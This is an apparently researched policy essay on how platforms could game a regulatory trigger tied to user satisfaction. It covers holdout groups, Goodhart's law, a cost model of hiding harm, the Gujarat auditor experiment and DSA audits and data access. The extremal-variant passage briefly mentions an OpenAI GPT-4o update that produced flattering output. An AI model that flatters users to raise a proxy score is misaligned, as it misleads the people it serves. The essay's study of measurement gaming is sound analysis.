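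A platform that collects answers every week has little reason to throw most of them away. Suppose the invented platform averages satisfaction over the last 13 weeks of the year and still collects 20,000 answers per group. Softening the feed for two of those weeks only shrinks the measured drop from 1.5 points to about 1.4, and the rule fires 94% of the time. Secret measurement dates are more useful for expensive checks that nobody can run continuously, such as an inspection of how well the firm maintains the holdout or a survey by the regulator itself.

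Averaging over a full year would understate the harm from a late launch. If the firm ships the harmful redesign at the end of September, production users have it for only three months of the year, so the average drop is about 0.4 points and the rule fires less than 1% of the time. In January the new holdout starts with the redesign already in place, so no later comparison detects it either. An average over the last quarter would count this launch in full but still miss one in the last week of December.

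### Overlapping holdouts

Moehring and colleagues want platforms to run holdouts continuously, but yearly holdouts can be continuous without overlapping. If one ends on the day the next begins, neither measures the effect of a launch just before that day. Moving the freeze to another known date would only change the firm's deadline for launching. If the date were secret, the firm would have to rely on luck to avoid measurement, and a harmful change shipped in June would have about an even chance of preceding the freeze.

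The overlapping holdouts that help expose poor upkeep also solve this problem more reliably. Suppose the platform starts one every six months and keeps each for a year. Any change it ships will be missing from a holdout that still has about six months or more to run. If the platform ships the redesign the day before one group freezes, that group will have the redesign, but the group that froze six months earlier won't. The final quarter of the older group's comparison will show the full 1.5-point drop, and the chance of a report will rise from almost nothing to 98%.

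Staggering the holdouts also exposes the intrusive prompt. The older holdout was frozen before the firm added the prompt, and production users no longer have it, so the prompt doesn't distort the comparison between them. To distort the comparisons for both holdouts, the firm would have to keep the prompt for more than six months.

One-year holdouts, even overlapping ones, still can't detect harm of 0.5 points a year. Instead of keeping one holdout for three years, the platform could add up the results of consecutive yearly holdouts. Three drops of 0.5 points make 1.5, and the standard error of the total is

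0.25 × √3 = 0.43 points.

If the firm had to report whenever the three-year total reached 1 point, it would do so about 88% of the time. With no real change, it would report falsely about 1% of the time. This method is less precise than a single three-year holdout, but the platform never has to keep a frozen version for more than a year. It assumes that each year's changes have the same effect whatever follows them. It also misses anything the firm ships just before a freeze, so it works best alongside staggered holdouts.

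Both methods are slow. A regulator that relies on three-year totals may learn of the harm two years after it began, when the people who made the decisions have moved on to other jobs.

### Launch logs

A dated list of every change would let an auditor look for bunching. Suppose a platform ships 200 changes a year, or about eight a fortnight. If it shipped 20 in the fortnight before the freeze, the odds of this happening by chance would be well under one in a thousand. The auditor would have good reason to ask why, though engineers might have been finishing their work before the holidays. Several years of logs would help the auditor tell whether launches were timed around the measurement or the holidays, especially if the regulator moved the freeze to a different month and the bunching moved with it.

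Counting launches won't reveal a single harmful redesign that goes out the day before the freeze. The log would need to include the results of any tests the firm ran on each change, so that the auditor could compare the effects of launches just before the freeze with those at other times. It should also record when the firm paused, weakened or restored a change. The firm would struggle to give an innocent explanation for an entry showing that notifications fell by half on the first day of the survey and returned to normal on the last.

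The logs can't expose slow harm from many small changes, because nothing about the dates would look unusual.

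## Whether the trigger itself becomes a target

The trigger attaches a duty to a number the firm can influence. This gives the firm a reason, which it would otherwise mostly lack, to pick a flattering survey question, neglect its holdout or time its launches. Most research on this problem consists of mathematical models, though one recent study simulates firms as they learn where a legal limit lies.

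### Goodhart's law and the regulator

In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation began setting targets for the money supply. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures banks had chosen as targets. That year the British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The line now appears in Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), which describes Britain's troubled experience with a new system of monetary control.

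In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry, Goodhart calls his remark a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. He adds a point that Strathern's better-known wording leaves out. Authorities that set a target also want to show that firms are meeting it, so they may hold back when they notice someone manipulating the figures. An agency that had promised to make social media safer would welcome a year without reports, and might not look closely at why.

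### Four ways the link can break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can destroy the relationship between a goal and its proxy. For a divergence trigger, the regulator's goal is a product that doesn't make people worse off. The regulator's own proxy for harm is a measured drop in satisfaction in a year when time spent has risen.

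The regressional variant can occur without bad intent. Every measurement includes some error, so selecting the highest measurements also selects for large errors. Suppose that true drops in satisfaction vary across platforms around an average of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the regulator investigates a platform that shows a drop of 1.5 points. If 20,000 people answered the survey in each group, the true drop is on average 1.2 points. If only 980 did, it is about 0.25 points, and most of the measured drop is sampling error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, because anyone who knows the size of the error can discount for it. The discount is right on average, but the regulator still can't identify which platforms' drops were exaggerated by error.

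In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the proxy outside the range in which anyone has checked that it tracks the outcome. Researchers might find that people who give an ordinary feed a high satisfaction score also sleep better and seldom regret the time they spent. If a platform then trains its ranking to maximise those scores, the feed may end up flattering people, much as OpenAI's GPT-4o update did. Users would give the feed high scores but sleep no better. This is harder to anticipate than a regressional effect because the relationship between proxy and outcome can change abruptly.

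Causal effects come from the regulator's own intervention. Suppose a ranking that favours angry posts makes people stay longer but leaves them less satisfied, so a divergence between time spent and satisfaction is a good sign of an angry feed. After a report, the regulator orders the platform to bring time spent back down, and the platform complies in good faith by introducing a daily time limit. This removes the divergence but not the angry posts, so the trigger no longer detects angry feeds.

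The adversarial variant involves someone whose aims differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known example is the story that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. The platform that adds an intrusive prompt before the freeze and then removes it for production users similarly creates a nuisance to get credit for ending it.

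A larger survey reduces regressional error but not the other three variants. Of these, a reporting duty itself encourages the adversarial variant, and a little algebra shows how the size of the incentive matters.

### A simple model of hiding

This model is only an illustration and uses invented numbers. Suppose time spent on a platform has clearly passed its own threshold. Let *d* be the true divergence, which here is the true drop in satisfaction, in points. The firm must report if the measured drop exceeds *T*. Reporting harms the firm by an amount *R*, through bad publicity, lost advertising and official questions.

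The firm can lower the measured drop by an amount *g*, at a cost of *kg*²/2. Small reductions cost little and each further one costs more, because the firm uses its easiest methods first. It might first reword a question, then degrade the holdout, which takes more work and puts more employees in a position to expose the manipulation. Economists commonly model manipulation this way. *Test Design under Falsification* (Skreta and Perez-Richet) studies tests whose subjects can pay to falsify the input, and *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) uses a squared cost as one of its cases.

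A firm whose true drop exceeds the threshold can either report and pay *R*, or hide just enough to reach the threshold, which means *g* = *d* − *T*. It hides whenever that is cheaper:

*k*(*d* − *T*)²/2 < *R*, which is the same as *d* < *T* + √(2*R*/*k*).

If *T* = 1, *R* = 8 and *k* = 4, with costs in millions of dollars, the square root equals 2 and the firm hides any drop between 1 and 3 points. If a report costs $2 million instead (*R* = 2), the square root equals 1 and the firm hides drops between 1 and 2 points.

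| True drop | Cost of hiding it | If a report costs $8 million | If a report costs $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | $0.5 million | Hides | Hides |
| 2.5 points | $4.5 million | Hides | Reports |
| 3.5 points | $12.5 million | Reports | Reports |

Only the worst cases reach the regulator. If platforms' true drops are spread evenly between 0 and 4 points, three-quarters of platforms should report. Only a third of the platforms that should report do so when a report costs $8 million, and two-thirds do when it costs $2 million. A legislature that reacted to a scandal by publicly shaming every firm that filed a report could therefore get fewer reports.

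A painful report also gives the firm a reason to improve the product, which this version of the model leaves out. Suppose the firm can also reduce the true drop by *f* points, at a cost of 12*f*²/2, which makes improvement three times as expensive as hiding. The cheapest way to get under the threshold is then to hide three-quarters of the excess and fix the other quarter. A firm with a true drop of 2 points would hide 0.75 points and make its users 0.25 points more satisfied.

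If the regulator can make hiding nine times as expensive by raising *k* from 4 to 36, the firm fixes three-quarters of the excess instead of one-quarter, and hides the rest. Changing the cost of a report doesn't change these shares. It affects only how large a drop can be before the firm reports it rather than fixing and hiding the excess. Inspections and penalties for hiding are therefore more likely to help users than harsher treatment of firms that report.

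### Bunching below the threshold

In the simple model, every firm that hides publishes a drop of almost exactly 1 point, and nobody publishes a figure between 1 and 3. Sampling error blurs this pattern. With 20,000 answers in each group, a firm that aimed for exactly 1 point would have to report half the time, so it does better to aim for between 0.5 and 0.75 points, depending on how large the true drop is. The extra hiding costs money, so when a report costs $8 million, the firm stops hiding the drop once it passes about 2.6 points instead of 3.

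A regulator could look for an unusual cluster of results just below the threshold, like the ambulance response times just under eight minutes in England. A second measurement from another source would be better evidence. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recount that English hospitals saw 90% of emergency patients within four hours according to official figures, but only 69% of patients surveyed said staff had seen them that quickly. Some patients may have misremembered or counted from a different starting point, but a gap of 21 percentage points is large enough to investigate.

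Bunching just below the threshold doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because a firm that withdraws a bad redesign when the drop reaches 0.9 points also ends up there. There may also be too few platforms to reveal a pattern. A cluster among 20 annual figures could easily be chance, whereas the English ambulance data covered a great many calls. Separate results for each country, age group and holdout would give the regulator more figures, but a single bad redesign could move them all together.

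### A simulation of firms that learn the rules

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) simulates what happens when a regulator publishes a rule in machine-readable form, so that a firm's software can test whether the firm complies. A divergence trigger would be easy to publish in this form because it consists of a few numbers and a formula.

Each simulated market has 80 firms and runs for 240 periods. The law caps the risk a firm may impose on consumers. In each period, a firm chooses one of seven strategies, which range from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. Firms learn which strategies are profitable by trial and error, and they also copy profitable competitors. The study runs each of five regulatory regimes 30 times and measures the share of firms whose actual risk is just inside the legal limit.

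This share rose from 36.7% under vague rules to 41.1% under machine-readable rules, and consumer harm rose from 0.175 to 0.202 on the model's own scale. The regulator, which saw only an imperfect reading of each firm's risk, would have seen a much larger change, with the share that appeared to be near the limit rising from 28.1% to 40.3%. This is because clearer rules made the readings more precise as well as changing how firms behaved. Bunching could mislead a real regulator in the same way if platforms began using larger surveys in the year the trigger took effect.

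Regularly updating the limit and the number of audits reduced harm slightly, to 0.194, but had no reliable effect on clustering. An anti-gaming version did better, with 38.0% of firms near the limit and harm of 0.177. It added some randomness to the audits and an outcome check. The check let the regulator step in when a noisy and partly delayed signal suggested consumer harm, even if the firm was inside the limit. The expected number of audits stayed the same.

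To find out which part mattered, He removed them one at a time in a smaller set of 12 runs.

| Design | Firms just inside the limit | Consumer harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full anti-gaming design | 38.3% | 0.177 |
| Without randomised audits | 38.9% | 0.179 |
| Without the outcome check | 39.7% | 0.197 |
| A third more audits only | 40.8% | 0.196 |

Removing the outcome check undid nearly all of the reduction in harm, while removing the randomness made little difference. For a divergence trigger, the closest equivalent to the outcome check would be evidence of harm from a source other than the firm, such as the regulator's own survey of users, which could prompt a review even if the trigger hadn't fired.

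The simulation can show that this kind of gaming is possible, but not how common it would be, because its costs and profits for each strategy are assumed rather than estimated from any industry. The clustering result also depends on how "near the limit" is defined. With a band nearly twice as wide, the difference in clustering between vague and machine-readable rules shrinks from about 4.5 percentage points to 1.2, and the anti-gaming design no longer reduces clustering. The simulated regulator was also weak. Under machine-readable rules, about 27% of firms were over the limit, and it caught about 4%.

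The value of the outcome check depends on how well the regulator can observe the real harm, which is hard to do for a social media feed without a holdout group.

### Whether to keep the threshold secret

If firms cluster just short of a threshold they can see, the regulator might do better to hide it. Jeremy Bentham argued similarly in 1830 that civil service candidates who can't predict the exam questions have to learn the whole subject. Bevan and Hood also drew the comparison with exams when they recommended less predictable targets for English hospitals.

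Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, worked out when it helps to keep an incentive formula uncertain. In their model, an employer needs a worker to put effort into two tasks, and only the worker knows which one he finds easier. If he knows the pay formula, he neglects one of the tasks. The employer can instead commit to choosing at random between two formulas, each favouring a different task. A worker who dislikes risk then does some of both tasks to insure himself against the formula he would like less.

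Keeping the pay formula secret exposes the worker to more risk, which the employer has to pay him to bear. Ederer and colleagues found that secrecy is more likely to be worthwhile if the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other, he strongly dislikes risk, and the employer benefits much more when both tasks get done. If he hardly minds risk, some open formula is always better.

That last condition is a problem for a trigger. Suppose the hypothetical platform's changes have lowered both satisfaction and sleep quality by 1.5 points, and the firm can hide a total of 0.75 points of decline across the two measures. If the law names satisfaction as the outcome measure, the firm hides all 0.75 points there, and the chance of a report is only 16%. If the regulator instead chooses the measure by coin toss after the year ends, the firm can still hide all 0.75 points on one measure, and the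 chance of a report is about 57%. Splitting the 0.75 points equally would raise the chance to 69%, so a firm that cares only about avoiding a report will concentrate on one measure.

The coin toss makes a report much more likely, but a law that used both measures every year would work even better. However the firm used its 0.75 points, the chance of a report would be at least 90%, and nothing would have to be secret. Examiners need unseen questions because they can't test everything a candidate should know, but a platform can ask its users two questions almost as easily as one.

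In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) uses speeding to compare hiding enforcement with announcing it. Suppose the police can watch one of ten stretches of road, drivers don't know which one, and speeding along a stretch is worth $20 to a driver. If the fine is $300, the expected fine is $30 per stretch, so drivers slow down on all ten. If the fine is $100, the expected fine is only $10, so drivers speed everywhere. The police would then do better to announce where they are, which at least slows the traffic there.

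Lazear concluded that schools should tell pupils exactly what a test will cover if the pupils find learning hard, and be vaguer with more able pupils. A trigger that only requires a firm to file a report is a weak deterrent, like a small fine, especially if the harmful change is very profitable. By this reasoning, the law should announce what it measures and accept that firms will pay more attention to those measures than to others.

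Bank regulators have tried both approaches in stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. The US agency that oversaw the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began such tests in 2002 and disclosed its model in full, as the law required. According to Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?*, the tests never exposed the companies' massive shortage of capital. The researchers it quotes suggest that the duty to disclose may have been one reason the agency's approach was static, which would make the regulator partly responsible for the damage.

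Secrecy can also deter useful activity. Banks complain that they may fail a test unexpectedly despite their best efforts, according to a summary of *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) shows that revealing the model leads to gaming, while hiding it can make banks avoid investments that would benefit society. The regulator can offset this by making the test easier, but some disclosure may still be best. A platform that couldn't predict when it would have to report might likewise delay an identity check that protects users but irritates them at first.

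A more basic difficulty is that a firm needs to know when the law requires it to report. Xufeng He argues that a regulator should use randomness to decide whom to inspect, not to create hidden legal requirements. Firms should also be told when an anti-gaming check affects them and why, and be able to have the decision reviewed. The case for unpredictable inspections is stronger. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) found that random bursts of enforcement can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, unannounced audits caught far more gaming than announced ones.

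A legislature could require every platform to file its figures each year, whatever they show. Platforms could then comply without knowing a threshold, and the regulator could use a confidential one to decide which filings to investigate. But a firm might still work out the threshold. If it knew that the threshold lay between 0.5 and 1.5 points, and each year it reported a drop at the midpoint of the remaining range and saw whether it was investigated, it would know the threshold to within an eighth of a point after three years. The regulator would therefore have to set a new threshold regularly.

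Lawmakers could also combine a public threshold with a general ban on arranging measurements mainly to avoid a report. Ederer and colleagues cite arguments that such vague standards reduce the gaming of tax rules. In the United States, however, a vague clause would invite the objection NetChoice is already making to Minnesota's law.

### Giving the number less weight

The regulator can instead keep the rule public and make less depend on it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) considers a decision-maker who relies on a number that people can inflate, as a bank relies on credit scores. The more weight the decision-maker gives the number, the more people inflate it. Some are much better at this than others, and the decision-maker can't tell who they are, so it can't simply subtract the inflation.

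In Frankel and Kartik's example, a decision-maker who has seen only honest data would give the number a weight of 1. People then begin to inflate the number, which makes the data less informative, and the decision-maker keeps adjusting the weight until it matches what the data justify, at 0.7. Frankel and Kartik show that committing to a lower weight, such as 0.6, makes decisions more accurate overall because people manipulate less, even though the improved data would justify a weight of 0.75.

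A regulator may find it hard to stick to 0.6 when the evidence seems to call for more. It would have to respond mildly to a large reported drop, perhaps while newspapers were demanding action. Frankel and Kartik also assume that manipulation is pure waste and that the decision-maker cares only about accuracy. But a regulator also wants firms to improve their products, so it has reason to give the reported number somewhat more weight than their model suggests.

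### Graded reporting

A single threshold does the opposite of what Frankel and Kartik recommend. If the threshold is 1 point, a firm at 1.01 points can avoid all the consequences by getting its figure down to 0.99, so a small manipulation gains it a great deal. A law could instead increase a firm's obligations in steps. A drop of 1 point might oblige the firm to send its data to the regulator, a drop of 2 points to explain itself in public, and a drop of 3 points to pay for a special audit.

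Suppose that each step adds $2 million to the firm's costs, instead of the $8 million that a report costs under the single threshold. A platform with a true drop of 2.5 points would have to spend $4.5 million to hide enough to avoid reporting altogether, which would save it only $4 million. Hiding half a point costs $0.5 million and saves $2 million, so the platform does that and reports a drop of 2 points. Under the single threshold, it would file no report. With the steps, every platform whose true drop is over 2 points files a report, and none of them hides more than a point.

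A law could abolish the steps and make the firm's costs rise smoothly with the measured drop. At $2 million per point, a firm with *k* = 4 would hide half a point however large its true drop was, because hiding any further amount would cost more than it saved. Results would no longer bunch anywhere. If all firms were alike, the regulator could add half a point to every measured drop to recover the true one.

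Hennessy and Goodhart analyse this kind of correction for prediction formulas. They find that people keep manipulating even though they gain nothing by it, because anyone who stopped would look worse than they are. In practice, hiding costs some firms less than others. A firm that could hide at a quarter of the cost would conceal 2 points, and the half-point correction would leave it looking far better than its competitors.

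Graded reporting produces more false alarms if the first step is low. With 20,000 answers in each group and no real change, a platform has about a 2% chance of measuring a drop of at least half a point, compared with three in 100,000 for a full point. These false alarms are tolerable if they only result in the regulator receiving some data. They would be much less tolerable if newspapers treated every first-step filing as a scandal, which would also bring back the sharp jump in consequences that graded reporting is meant to remove.

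### Several triggers at once

Thomas and Uminsky recommend judging performance by several metrics because it is harder to game them all at once. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including work quality and mentoring colleagues. Suppose that, in the hiding model, a firm must report if any of five outcome measures falls by more than a point, and all five have fallen equally. The firm has to pay to hide each drop, so when a report costs $8 million, it stops hiding them and reports once each drop exceeds about 1.9 points, compared with 3 points for a single measure.

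Using several measures works only if the firm has to game each one differently. Results on five questions in the same questionnaire would all improve if the platform softened its feed during the survey or neglected the holdout. Hennessy and Goodhart similarly find that when a decision-maker averages several prediction formulas, manipulation falls, and it falls further the more the formulas differ from one another. A better set of measures would combine a satisfaction survey, the share of users who have left, complaints to an outside body and the regulator's own poll.

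Extra measures bring more false alarms, and a low first step makes the problem worse. If five independent measures each had a half-point step, a platform on which nothing had changed would reach at least one step about 11% of the time. Requiring two of the five measures to fall that far would cut this to about 0.5%, but the rule would then miss a harm that showed up in only one measure, such as lost sleep. A sensible compromise would be for one measure to trigger a private filing and two to trigger a public report.

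No list can include a problem that nobody has thought of, so Thomas and Uminsky want organisations to combine metrics with first-hand accounts from the people affected. A regulator could ask each platform to submit a sample of written survey comments along with the scores. However, the platform could choose which comments to submit unless the regulator drew the sample.

### When a gamed trigger is still worth having

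*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) distinguishes a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which pushing up a proxy eventually stops helping, from a strong one, in which it does harm. Which version applies depends on how the error in the proxy is distributed. If the errors follow a bell curve, only a very weak version holds. If very large errors are common enough, then among the highest-scoring cases, higher scores tend to go with worse outcomes.

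For a trigger, much of the error in the published figures is the amount that each firm hides. If all firms hide similar amounts, the figures are too favourable but still rank the platforms in roughly the right order. If a few firms are exceptionally good at hiding, they will dominate the top of the list. An honest platform with a 1.2-point drop would file a report, while a competitor skilled at hiding could have a 2.5-point drop, publish a drop of 0.7 points and file nothing. Users and advertisers who moved from the first to the second would be worse off than without the law.

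In the hiding model, firms report only when their drop really is large, so a regulator can trust the reports it receives but can be misled when a firm doesn't report. When a report costs $8 million, a platform that files nothing may have a drop of up to 3 points. A regulator that understands this loses little by having the trigger and learns about some of the worst cases. But if it takes the lack of a report as evidence that nothing is wrong, and cancels its own survey to save money, it may know less than it did before the trigger existed.

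Gaming can also hurt people directly, as it did patients at Bristol Eye Hospital. A firm that neglected a holdout of 260,000 people would give them more spam and a worse feed for a year. It would also spoil the comparison for its own staff, who might have used the holdout before the law existed to learn which changes users disliked.

A trigger that firms game is therefore most likely to be worth keeping if a report has mild consequences, hiding a drop is expensive, and the regulator has another source of information about users. An agency that also wanted to press firms strongly to improve would need to do so by other means, such as punishing proven manipulation much more heavily than a large reported drop.

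## Who should hold the data and what deters gaming

How difficult and risky it is for a firm to hide a drop in user satisfaction depends on who checks its figures, who else can measure its users' satisfaction, and what the firm loses if it is caught. The best evidence on checking comes from an experiment with factories in western India.

### Auditors whom the firm neither chooses nor pays

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors for filing false reports. Plants said they paid about $480 for an audit, but an honest one cost roughly $800 for a typical textile plant, so auditors were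 probably skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and changed the system for a random half of them for two years. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover an honest audit.
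- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not where it would happen.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 50% more per audit than the least accurate quarter.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-checks were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. The back-checks ruled out the possibility that the auditors' readings bunched below the limit because plants were cleaning up just enough to comply.

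Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut false compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement came from incentives and not from hiring more honest auditors. The improvement was incomplete, since even under the new system 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

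Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties once the regulator had accurate figures. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average effect, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Even so, the experiment shows that more honest measurement can improve the outcome as well as the reports. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

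Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts of the scheme only as a package, so nobody knows how well each would work alone. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Higher pay without back-checks would probably have achieved little, since an auditor could have kept the extra money and filed the same report. About 30% of plants filed no audit in the first year under either system. They also warn that the back-checkers might begin colluding with auditors if the scheme ran longer.

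### Back-checking a holdout

A regulator could back-check a platform by paying another company to survey a fresh random sample of users in both groups. Suppose satisfaction on the invented platform has really fallen by 1.5 points, but the firm deletes enough unfavourable answers to report 0.7. If both surveys have 20,000 answers per group, the standard error of the discrepancy is

0.25 × √2 = 0.35 points,

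and a standard test would detect the false report about 62% of the time. With only 5,000 answers per group in the back-check, it would do so about 30% of the time.

The second survey would not help if the firm had instead neglected the holdout's spam filters, because holdout users really would be less satisfied and the survey would confirm the 0.7-point drop. The back-check would also have to cover how the firm maintains the holdout. Many of Gujarat's auditors appear to have made up their readings, so the experiment is strong evidence about fraud but only indirect evidence about firms that game a measure while reporting accurate figures.

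Random checks also deter less when firms file rarely. A Gujarat auditor who falsified the readings from ten visits, each with an independent 20% chance of a back-check, had an 89% chance of having at least one false reading checked. A platform might file only once a year, so at the same rate it would be checked about once every five years. It would be better to check a random part of every filing.

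Random assignment is also harder when few firms have the necessary skills. An auditor might need months to understand a platform's ranking system, and the regulator might have to exclude firms that sell the platform other services. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning a client's business is expensive.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms hire and pay their own auditors for the annual audits, as AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group, pointed out when the European Commission was drafting the audit rules. The same arrangement failed in Gujarat. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of services under this regime (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

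Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that the firms did little testing of their own and avoided interpreting the law. In its audit of Facebook, EY copied out each legal requirement and, where the wording was vague, added Facebook's own definition, such as within 72 hours for "timely" handling of complaints. An auditor who accepts such definitions is checking whether the firm meets its own standard, though Tech Policy Press' *From Ambiguity to Accountability* defends them as a useful way to clarify what platforms and auditors expect.

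EY also stated that it gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms. An audit of a holdout on the same terms could confirm that the firm had retrained the models as often as it planned, without assessing whether that was often enough. A trigger would at least give auditors something more definite to check than the DSA's broad duty to assess "systemic risks", provided the law set the numbers.

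An auditor that is stricter than its peers can be replaced, as happened at X. In the first round, X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to conclude that its client had broken the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. X declined to carry out the related recommendations, citing an ongoing Commission investigation, and then replaced FTI with BDO. According to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*, BDO gave no conclusion on the obligations that the Commission was investigating. BDO was following guidance from an industry group, which argues that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen.

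X could have had other reasons for the change, and some EU audit regimes require clients to rotate auditors. But other auditors now have reason to expect that they will lose a client if they criticize it. It also means a platform under investigation may receive less scrutiny from its auditor than one nobody suspects.

Auditors do sometimes criticise the firms that pay them. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing to check every visitor's age, and that its audit rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub still refused. In the year before the Gujarat study began, by contrast, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants studied. An accurate report is more likely to change a firm's behaviour if the firm expects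 someone to act on it.

### Surveys that the firm does not run

Regulators such as Ofcom in Britain and the eSafety Commissioner in Australia run their own surveys about harmful experiences online. The University of Southern California surveys American adults about good and bad experiences on each platform for its Neely Social Media Index. A regulated firm can't choose the questions in these surveys or end the surveys when it dislikes the answers.

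The surveys are small by a platform's standards, though. Suppose a regulator surveys 2,000 of the invented platform's users each year, choosing new people each time. The standard error of the year-on-year change is about 0.8 points, so the survey would detect a 1.5-point drop just under half the time. If the regulator surveyed the same 2,000 people both years, and their answers had a correlation of 0.6 between years, the standard error would fall to 0.5 points and the survey would detect the drop about 85% of the time.

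Without a holdout group, the survey still couldn't show whether the platform's own changes were responsible for a change in satisfaction. Subtracting the change in satisfaction on a competing platform would remove the effect of, say, an election campaign that lowered satisfaction everywhere. But it would also add the competitor's sampling error, which would reduce the chance of detection from 85% to about 56%. The comparison could also be distorted if the competitor had changed its own product.

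The regulator could solve this by putting its own questions to users inside and outside the platform's holdout. Ordinary recruitment would yield too few holdout users, since a 1% holdout would supply only about 20 of 2,000 respondents. The platform would therefore have to hand over a list of accounts in each group, and the regulator's contractor would send the invitations. To prevent the platform from giving respondents special treatment, the contractor should ask for the entire holdout and draw the sample itself.

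### Browser experiments and donated data

Researchers can run their own small experiments on volunteers who install a browser extension. They could, for example, move angry posts lower for a random half of the volunteers and ask everyone a month later how satisfied they were. If that half were more satisfied than the rest, the researchers would have good evidence that angry posts were making those users less satisfied.

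Researchers could not use this method to measure the effect of a year of product changes, because the extension can rearrange only the posts that the platform sends and can't restore last year's feed. Thorburn and colleagues add that many platforms defend against automated data collection, and that an extension has to alter the page without noticeably slowing it. Some platforms let users switch to a chronological feed, which gives researchers another comparison, but only with an alternative that the firm already offers.

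Users can also request their own data under EU privacy law and donate it to researchers. The donated data might show that in March a platform began showing more videos about dieting. But according to *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026), TikTok's exports have often contained only links and timestamps, not the videos, and once a link expires nobody can tell what the user saw. The researchers would also have to survey the donors to learn whether the change made people less satisfied.

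### Researcher access under Article 40

Since 2023, Article 40 of the DSA has let researchers ask a platform directly for data that is already public on its site. The right to apply for non-public data through a national regulator took full effect only in October 2025 (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*).

Non-public data would be far more useful for a divergence trigger because it includes the results of internal tests. Thorburn and colleagues thought Article 40 probably covers experiments a platform has already run, which would include an existing holdout. But researchers must know an experiment exists before they can ask for its results. A public register that listed holdouts without their results would give researchers that information.

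Most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so most requests must go through the Irish regulator. When the law firm Matheson reviewed the process in 2026 (*Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*), the regulator had not yet used its power to demand non-public data and had reportedly rejected one application. Even after the regulator approves a request, the platform can ask for amendments, which may lead to mediation. A researcher who applied after a harmful launch might wait a long time for the data.

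Public data has been hard to obtain too, at least from X. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports the Commission's finding that X accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for data access failures. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give one organisation access until the end of June for research on the Hungarian elections.

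The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies on 15 July. X promised free access, faster decisions and terms of service that no longer forbid eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, calls this a partial victory but doubts it will last. Among the applications one project had tracked, X had not granted any researcher direct access.

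Better access would still leave gaps. Stravato Emes cites studies in which the platforms' research tools omitted about half of what users saw on Instagram's Explore page and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's main feed. Even complete records of what people saw would not show how it affected them. A regulator can use public data to find that a ranking change promoted different posts, but would need survey answers from comparable groups to learn whether the change lowered satisfaction.

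### How Meta cleaned up its ad library

Firms can also game outside measures. Meta's Ad Library is a public, searchable database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In 2024 Japanese regulators were using it to look for scams, and Meta feared that Japan would make the company verify every advertiser. A Reuters investigation based on internal documents, which Carrier Management (2025) republished, describes how Meta responded.

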